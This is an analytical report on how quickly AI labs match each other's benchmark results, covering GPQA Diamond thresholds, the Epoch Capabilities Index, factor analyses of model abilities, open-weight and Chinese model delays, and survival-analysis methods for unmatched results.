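| Long flat stretch, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

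A curve can flatten because scores have reached the ceiling, because the technology is stuck or because researchers have lost interest, and its shape alone isn't enough to tell which. A long flat stretch may also end suddenly, as it does in the third group of curves. More than a fifth of the curves fit this pattern best, and the researchers concluded that progress on benchmarks was hard to predict.

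These curves are weak evidence about whether other labs match a result, because they track only the record, whoever holds it. A curve would look the same whether ten groups or none soon reached each new record. The data also end before any of today's competing chatbots were released, and most of the systems in them came from a research culture in which people published their methods.

### When each lab passed a fixed score

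Dated scores for each lab show more directly whether other labs later reach the same result. GPQA Diamond is useful here because Epoch AI tested models from many labs itself, up to September 2025. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to reach 70%, and five other labs reached that score within four and a half months. The dates below are the release dates of the versions that Epoch AI tested.

| Lab | First model to reach 70% | Release date | Score | Days after o1 |
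|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | 17 December 2024 | 76–77% | – |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 72% | 34 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 77–80% | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 84% | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 76% | 113 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 29 April 2025 | 71% | 133 |

Forecasters expect this pattern, and it is strong evidence that other labs soon match a first result on a famous test of this kind. The exact dates are less reliable because the standard error is about three points, so DeepSeek and Alibaba might have landed on the other side of the threshold with a different set of questions.

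The choice of threshold also matters. Anthropic was the first lab to reach 80% if its best score, which rounds to exactly 80%, counts. Otherwise, Google was first, a month later. OpenAI reached 80% in April 2025 with o3, and xAI did in July with Grok 4. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had reached 70% quickly, were still below 80% at the end of Epoch AI's data.

Three well-known labs had not reached 70% by then. Meta's best score was 67%, Mistral's was 60%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 55%. Yet Vals AI lists a version of Kimi K2 at 71.5%. A 16-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so the two testers probably used different versions or settings. The choice of tester could therefore determine whether a forecast that Kimi K2 would reach 70% came true.

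A year later, most of the labs that had been behind had caught up. In the Vals AI table of September 2026, the best models from ten labs score between 88% and 95%. The labs are Google, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba, Anthropic, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai. Google leads, but its margin over each of the others except Z.ai is small enough to be due to chance.

Mistral's best model scores 68.4%, more than twenty months after o1. That is too close to 70% to show that the model is below that line, but it is far below the other ten labs' scores. Another Mistral model, Medium 3.5, scores only 34.9%, not much better than guessing among four options, so there may have been a problem with the run. On these scores, the other ten labs all reached 80%, so the claim that every leading lab did is true only if the list excludes Mistral.

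Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because the scores have saturated. This makes sense for a company that wants to rank the best models, but its table won't show later progress by the slowest labs, for example if Mistral's next model reaches 80%.

On some other tests in Epoch AI's data, with scores taken from outside leaderboards, fewer labs had caught up by the summer of 2025. On SimpleBench, a set of common-sense problems that people find easy, Google was the first to pass 50%, in March. OpenAI followed after 22 days, Anthropic after 58 and xAI after 106. DeepSeek's best score was 41%, and Alibaba, Meta and Moonshot were all at 31% or lower. On the programming test Aider Polyglot, Google was the first to reach 70%, on the same day in March, and OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI followed by July. Moonshot had reached 59%, Alibaba 50% and Meta 16%.

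No other lab had matched OpenAI on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, which asks about simple physical scenes. OpenAI's o3 scored 52% in April 2025 and its GPT-5 scored 66% in August, while Google's best score was 48% and Anthropic's was 39%. Only these three labs had scores on the test, and four months is a short time for the other two to catch up. The 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were all text-only, so this visual test would not have qualified.

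## What labs' scores have in common and where they stay different

Several labs soon matched OpenAI on GPQA Diamond, but by August 2025 none had done so on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test. Labs that catch up on one test should soon catch up on the other if both mostly measure the same general ability, but catching up on one is a poor guide to the other if they measure separate skills. Researchers have tried to find out how much benchmarks measure the same ability by comparing many models' scores on many of them.

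### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from the assumption that each model has a single general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the mathematics. They give each model m an ability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model should score close to 0% on a benchmark far too hard for it, 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and close to 100% on a benchmark far too easy. The slope sets how quickly scores rise in between.

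Ho and colleagues estimated the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. They searched for the values that came closest to reproducing all the scores. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

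Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 158 and a slope of 0.2 (both numbers are invented). A model with an ability of 160 should score 60%, one with 156 should score 40%, and one with 150 should score 17%. The formula does not depend on which lab trained the model. If it were exactly right, the first good score would show how hard the benchmark is, and every other lab would match that score once its own models reached the same general ability.

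A rival will usually need slightly more than that, because records tend to go to models that do better on a benchmark than their general ability predicts, through luck or a special strength. If the leader in this example scored 60% when the formula predicted 55%, a rival that scored as predicted would need about one more point of ability than the leader to reach 60%.

On average, the fitted formula accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It was fitted to these same scores, so it would probably do worse on a benchmark left out of the fit. It is least reliable for brand-new benchmarks. First results often come in when nearly every model scores close to zero. The data then contain little information about where the steep part of the curve begins, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the benchmark's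 difficulty in such cases.

### How closely benchmarks agree

A simpler check is whether different benchmarks put models in the same order. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks order the models identically and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's note on methods gives 15 benchmarks and has the last two figures the other way round, probably by mistake.)

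If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.73 means that a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about 77% of the time. The figure is about 75% for benchmarks in different categories and 80% for benchmarks in the same category, which still rank about one pair of models in five differently. A coding result therefore predicts which model will do better at mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test would.

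The correlations also depend heavily on which models are included. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and its results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released six years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlation. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so their order is more likely to differ from one benchmark to another. Forecasters usually want to compare rival labs' current models, for which the correlation is probably below 0.73.

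### Taking out the passage of time

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much of the agreement comes from newer models being better at everything. He used data from 6 July 2026 from a public leaderboard whose operator runs every model through the same tests. The main analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

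Zhu then ran a factor analysis to estimate a few hidden quantities that could explain why the scores move together. With three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on this factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each model only once, the fall was 24 points.

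*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a similar result for 19 models on five older benchmarks. A single component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores before he removed the time trend and 77% afterwards. So a common factor seems to remain among models of the same age, and a lab that is ahead on one test tends to be ahead on others.

Removing the time trend is right when comparing models released around the same time, but a mistake when predicting whether lab B's later models will reach lab A's current score. The trend is some of the best evidence for that prediction, because it shows that newer models tend to improve on nearly everything at once. However, it may not continue, and a trend across all labs can hide one lab that has stopped improving.

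Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. This would count against the forecasters' assumption, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. The benchmarks were also getting too easy for the newest models, and small differences near the maximum score are often noise. Zhu's much larger and more recent sample still has a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single dominant factor, accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores come from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so its support is only partly independent.

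In the test most useful to forecasters, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other 11. He did this for four benchmarks that imitate professional work or tasks with many steps. A model's average score on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The average did better than the three factors with decision-tree methods, but those methods predicted less well overall. A model's particular strengths on other benchmarks can therefore predict some of the differences that its average misses. The test was slightly easy because the other three work benchmarks were still available as predictors.

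### The Claude component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to see how models differ beyond general ability. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on.

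The largest component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variation, much less than in Zhu's data. The choice of benchmarks probably explains some of the difference. Epoch AI's collection includes tests of vision and computer use, while Zhu excluded the only test with images from his main analysis. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from similar models.

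The next component was only barely larger than random data would produce. These benchmarks had the largest weights in it:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
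| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | Predict what happens in simple physical scenes | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model gets a high value on this component if it is better at agent tasks, which require many actions in a row, than at vision and mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models. The five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI.

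It is easy to explain a weak component after seeing which models score highest on it, but Ho and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in a different way, by comparing models' actual scores with the ones the ECI formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images, where Google's Gemini models did better. Both analyses use Epoch AI's data, so they aren't independent, but they fit what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities, and they also fit OpenAI's unmatched lead in visual physics in 2025.

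### One ability or many

Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. A lab can only raise that ability, which makes its models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and a lab has to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so labs develop all of them.

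Some AI systems have been good at only one task, and others at many. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Labs' scores could correlate across benchmarks because the scores depend on one general ability, or because labs invest in many separate abilities at once. In the first case, a lab that reaches the leader's general level will match its results even on tests the lab has never heard of, and it can't stay behind in one area for long while keeping up in the rest. In the second case, labs match results where they choose to invest, so they will probably match a famous coding benchmark but may never match an obscure one. A gap might last for years and then close within months once a lab decides to spend money on it. If investment in AI fell,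 labs would have to choose which abilities to pay for, and they would match fewer of each other's results.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the labs' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but this isn't conclusive either, because specialised training might also improve performance on other tasks.

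A better test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no lab could have trained for. If scores on it still followed general ability, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the labs trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

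Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the leaderboard that Zhu used, came fairly close to this test in October, when it rebuilt its index so that 60% of it comes from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. One would expect this if open-weight developers had concentrated on the public tests, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that they do so more than other labs. But Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects and difficulty of the tests, and points on the old and new indexes aren't equivalent. Comparing public and private tests of the same skill would be better.

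### Claude models in 2026

The models on Epoch AI's lists of the most and least Claude-like date from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which can be used to check newer models. These scores keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimate a model's ability from its results in one subject. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The method needs only two benchmarks in a subject, so some scores rest on very little data.

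Claude models have kept their advantage in software. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations have had it, including the most recent ones as of May. GPT-6 Astra later took the overall lead, with a general ECI of 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Fable 5.1 led on software, 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

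Claude's weakness in mathematics has mostly gone. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had Math-ECIs within one point of their general scores, a smaller gap than earlier Claude models had. Claude also improved sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the benchmarks that had defined the Claude component. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was below 10% in early 2026, while Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version of the test and GPT-5.5 about 75%. Anthropic had therefore passed OpenAI in a supposedly weak area, but OpenAI moved ahead again when GPT-6 Astra set a Math-ECI record of 170.

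Vision is harder to judge. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. Fable 5.1 scored only 46.2%, about 25 points below GPT-6 Astra, though the two are just two points apart on the general ECI. That gap is only weak evidence of the old pattern, because OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came within about 5 points of the leaders. Chartography is also a single benchmark from a company that sells data to AI labs.

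The 2026 scores fit the contingent world better than a purely deep one. If all tests drew on one ability, Claude models shouldn't have had a lasting advantage in software, or a weakness in mathematics that later nearly disappeared. But these differences are small compared with overall progress. OpenAI's best general ECI rose by 16 points in about a year, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software equals two to three months of progress. A lab's known weakness in an area is a reason to expect it to take longer to match other labs' results there, but only rarely a reason to expect that it never will.

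Models with almost the same overall score can also differ in ways that matter. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, but a buyer can learn very little from those scores about which is better at a particular job. Leading an index also doesn't mean that a model can do the job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the ECI in November both fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

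### What users' votes show

So far the evidence has come mostly from tests with fixed answers. Raman and colleagues, whose theory allows for both convergence and specialisation, looked for each in ratings from LM Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and the analysis uses eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

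The field has become much more crowded near the top. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of labs within 100 points of the leader rose by a factor of 2.4, so one lab with many similar models can't be the only cause. But new labs joined the leaderboard during this time, and tenth place gets closer to first when more models compete, even if none of the original followers has caught up.

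Some differences between labs lasted throughout the period studied. Raman and colleagues measured each lab's relative strengths and weaknesses by subtracting the lab's overall strength and the general level of each category from its best model's scores. In 29 of the 104 combinations of lab and category, the lab was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. For example, Anthropic was always relatively weak in the English category, and Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing.

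Chance alone can't easily explain all 29 combinations that kept the same sign for more than two years. If each combination were equally likely to be positive or negative every quarter, we would expect almost none to do so. Labs often keep the same best model for several quarters, which makes unchanged signs more likely. But even if each lab had only five separate chances to change, luck would produce just six or seven. The other 75 combinations changed sign at least once, so most relative strengths were temporary or too small to measure.

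Whether two labs look alike depends a great deal on what the tests cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar profiles in these ratings, with both relatively strong at following instructions and handling long prompts, but Epoch AI's component analysis puts them at opposite ends. The ratings' eight categories include no vision or computer-use tasks, where Epoch AI found many of the differences.

Raman and colleagues also asked whether labs improve most where they trail. They studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 labs replaced its highest-rated model. In each category, they compared the improvement with how far the old model had trailed the best rival. A 10-point larger gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 labs.

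Regression to the mean could produce part of this. If a model's mathematics rating is too low by chance, its gap looks too large, and the next model's rating will probably be higher even if the lab has done nothing to improve its mathematics. Raman and colleagues corrected for the uncertainty in the ratings, which barely changed the result. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each half. Chance differences between the halves produced an apparent catch-up of about 1 point for every 10 points of gap, far less than 4.8.

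These checks account for noise in the votes, but not for real variation from one model to the next. A lab may train one model that is unusually bad at mathematics, and its next model may return to the lab's normal standard without any special effort. The analysis also compares each lab with its own average over only about nine releases, and comparisons based on so few releases tend to exaggerate catch-up. The catch-up is probably real, but I would not rely much on the figure of 4.8.

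Another analysis by Raman and colleagues is more relevant to first results. A gap can be large because a lab's own model is weak or because a rival's is strong, so they separated the two causes. Labs improved more where their own previous model had been weak, but not where the best rival was especially strong. If labs closed half of any gap, whatever its cause, a rival's 10-point gain should have come with nearly 5 points of extra improvement. The estimate was slightly below zero, and its margin of error excluded 5. There is therefore no sign in the data that one lab's breakthrough in a category raises the others' scores.

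Votes are also an imperfect measure of accuracy. People may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, and few users can check a difficult proof. When two models write answers that seem excellent, voters may rate them equally even if one makes far fewer mistakes on hard problems. This could explain some of the crowding at the top, much as scores bunch together on a benchmark that has become too easy.

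### How much comes from compute

If models from different labs improve on many tests at once, growth in computing power is an obvious possible cause. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates its importance from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The study uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fits this equation:

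log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + lab effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The period effect captures improvements in methods that all labs share, and the lab effect captures how efficiently a particular lab uses its compute. All else equal, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

The study attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. In its data, the training compute of the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in methods were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. By the equation, 5,000 times as much compute would raise a score of 20% to about 82%, while a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency would raise it to only 33%.

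The 80 to 90% comes from breaking down the scores of two top models, Llama 2 70B from the start of the period and GPT-4.5 from the end. It describes how the frontier rose over that period, not what separates two leading labs today, whose compute differs by far less than 5,000-fold. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size, so its compute is an estimate. The data end when reasoning models were still new, and the measure leaves out the compute those models use while answering.

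Below the frontier, labs differ widely. Lab effects explain 14 to 18% of the differences in performance, and some labs get the same score with far less compute than others. The study estimates that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. These estimates need care because the study counts the use of teacher models as part of a lab's "secret sauce", so a lab that distils a rival's model can look efficient when the rival did much of the training. A lab that trained its models with this kind of test in mind would also look efficient.

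The study also shows how quickly the compute needed to match old results falls. Among the major labs, it fell 50-fold for a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro (15% after correcting for guessing).

Models from the same lab also differ widely. After controlling for compute, release period and lab, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems the ratio was 186, perhaps because some labs had worked specifically on mathematics. So when one of a lab's models matches a rival's score, another of its models trained with the same amount of compute may fall well short.

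## How long other labs take to match a first result

Models tend to improve on many tests at once, so a lab that trails on one test will usually reach the leader's score eventually. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely, from about six weeks to ten months for Chinese and open-weight models in 2026. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people use, what they count as a match, and how they treat results that nobody has matched yet.

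### Timing each score separately

The most direct method is to set thresholds on a benchmark, for example every five percentage points, and measure the time between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

Researchers applied this method to 17 benchmarks in 2026 and collected about 110 data points. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. In both groups the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The groups have no benchmark in common, so a few unusual benchmarks are unlikely to explain the trend.

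An open model often passes several thresholds at once, some of which closed models passed earlier than others. Suppose one closed model passes 50% in January and a newer one passes 60% in June. An open model that scores 62% in September closes an eight-month gap and a three-month gap. The average is 5.5 months, although the open model is only three months behind at the highest threshold it passed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 closed one gap of about ten months, though it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

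The method works only if each benchmark has scores for all the important models. If nobody tested the open model that would have passed a threshold first, the measured gap is too long. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each threshold, whether the recorded models could plausibly have been the first to pass it, and they dropped the doubtful cases. They overruled Claude several times, always to restore a gap it had rejected. A lucky score can also make a gap start too early, and this is more likely to happen with closed models because most benchmarks test more of them than open ones.

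### Why the gap is wider on private tests

The researchers suspect that developers of open models either fail to remove test questions from their training data or train their models to do well on the public tests. Either practice would raise public scores more than private ones.

Hosting problems may also contribute to the gap. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a faulty set-up at such a company can lower an open model's score. Some of the private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and closed models' developers may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them to the labs' servers. If this raised the closed models' scores, the lags were measured from too early a date. The reasoning tests had the largest gap and were all private, so their subject may matter as well as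 their secrecy.

CAISI (2026) found a similar difference for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's published scores, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results and ran the model on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so false reporting is an unlikely explanation. These are some of CAISI's scores:

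| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME mathematics (public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges from a public platform | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench software tasks (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's model trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the two tests with hidden tasks and by 14 on hacking challenges from a public platform, so the hidden tasks probably do not explain the whole gap. The mathematics test is nearly saturated and leaves little room for a gap, while the hacking and software tests are much harder. A developer can make a model look up to date by reporting mostly easy tests, without training it on any of the questions.

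The ECI, which includes many public tests, gives nearly the same delay for V4 Pro as CAISI does. V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, and came out eight and a half months later. Public tests can evidently show a long delay if the index adjusts for their difficulty.

The threshold researchers guess that the gap is even larger on real work, because closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. They call this speculation, and their benchmark data can't test it.

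### Average delays on the ECI

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months. The two figures are weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the first averages over score levels and the second over days.

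Both figures count statistical ties as matches. For the May estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores. An open model counted as having caught a past leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score, the average delay rises from four months to six. Under the more lenient rule, the less certain the scores are, the sooner a follower counts as having caught up.

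Chinese models have taken longer. Epoch AI found that they trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Open models as a whole were only three months behind, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that the Chinese comparison used a stricter rule for ties, which required models to be within one ECI point of each other. Another is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was rated level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024. When the threshold researchers counted only Chinese open models, they also found a larger gap before that model's release, but little difference afterwards.

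The gap in hacking ability seems to have followed a different trend. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026, according to AISI figures quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The gap may have shrunk in hacking while it grew on other tests, or the choice of models and tests may explain the difference.

All these averages compare released models, so the true delay is longer if a closed lab is withholding a better one.

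### Why a new leader does not mean that every lab has caught up

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leading models by June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by o1, lasted 98 days.

Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long rivals need to match a result, because a model can lose the lead to a newer model from the same lab. In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, eight of the 17 changes of leader since GPT-4 were from one OpenAI model to another. The other nine were between labs, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led during that period. OpenAI held first place for seven months from April 2025, with four successive models, and for another six months from December 2025.

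Some of these changes are also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 with a lead of 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

When a new lab takes the lead, the other labs may still trail the previous leader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days, scoring 162.5 points to 161.7. By 1 September, more than four months after GPT-5.5 Pro's release, no model from a third lab had scored above 157.3. On these scores, a forecast that another lab would match GPT-5.5 Pro within two months would have been correct, but not a forecast that all the leading labs would.

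### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, could be level with the frontier or many months behind it, depending on the measure. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, the programming that produces web pages. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months.

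Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking or the use of very long texts. The few that involved mathematics were not the hardest available.

The delays in this table are backward-looking:

| Measure | Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
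|---|---|
| Front-end coding | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old |
| ExploitBench | Full success on 0 of 41 tasks, against an average of 20 for the best models |

The two indexes differ partly in which skills raise a model's score. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems, which were K3's strengths, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. The ECI has no hand-set weights. scaling01 had only a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3. Epoch AI's later figure of 157.3 falls between the scores of the same two OpenAI models, from February and March, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is unchanged.

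Fitting a trend line to each country's best models, instead of comparing K3 with its nearest neighbours, raises the estimated delay to 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. Trend lines give less weight to the latest release, which is sensible if K3 was a lucky outlier but misleading if Moonshot had started to improve faster.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never achieved full success, which means being able to run any code on the target. K3's overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. On The Last Ones, K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models had reached 28.5.

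The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release but ninth by mid-September. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division had passed it. A follower's delay is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a month every month until its next release. On the ECI, K3 was about 4.9 months behind in July, interpolating between the two OpenAI models. On 1 September it was still the best Chinese model, but the delay had grown to 6.4 months. Estimates of the delay made in the week of a big release therefore tend to be too short.

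### Estimates from autumn 2026

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

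The best open models are also too large for most people to run. On an index in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. Someone who needs a model that runs on their own machine will therefore wait longer than 4.4 months.

Other estimates are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, while people have kept saying China is catching up.

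In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the delay could grow to nine months as Chinese labs lose access to rented chips and find distillation harder. This is a projection, but there are signs of a wider gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That 18-point gap can't be compared directly with July's because the index changed in October.

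### Waits that have not ended

An average of past delays leaves out the results that nobody has matched yet. Suppose five first results have the following histories:

| Result | Months observed | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Yes |
| C | 5 | Not yet |
| D | 6 | Yes |
| E | 9 | Not yet |

The three finished waits average 4.3 months. The two unfinished waits, C and E, have already lasted longer than that, and E has lasted more than twice as long. Even if rivals matched both results tomorrow, the average of all five waits would be 5.4 months.

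The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, makes use of the unfinished waits. It estimates S(t), the chance that a result is still unmatched after t months, by multiplying one factor for each time at which a match occurred:

S(t) = product of (1 − matches at that time / results still being followed just before it)

At three months, one of the five results is matched, so S falls to 4/5, or 0.8. At four months, one of the remaining four is matched, and S falls to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. Result C leaves the calculation at five months without changing S, because we know only that its wait is longer than five months. At six months, only D and E are left, and the match for D lowers S to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. The median is the first time at which S is 0.5 or less, which is six months.

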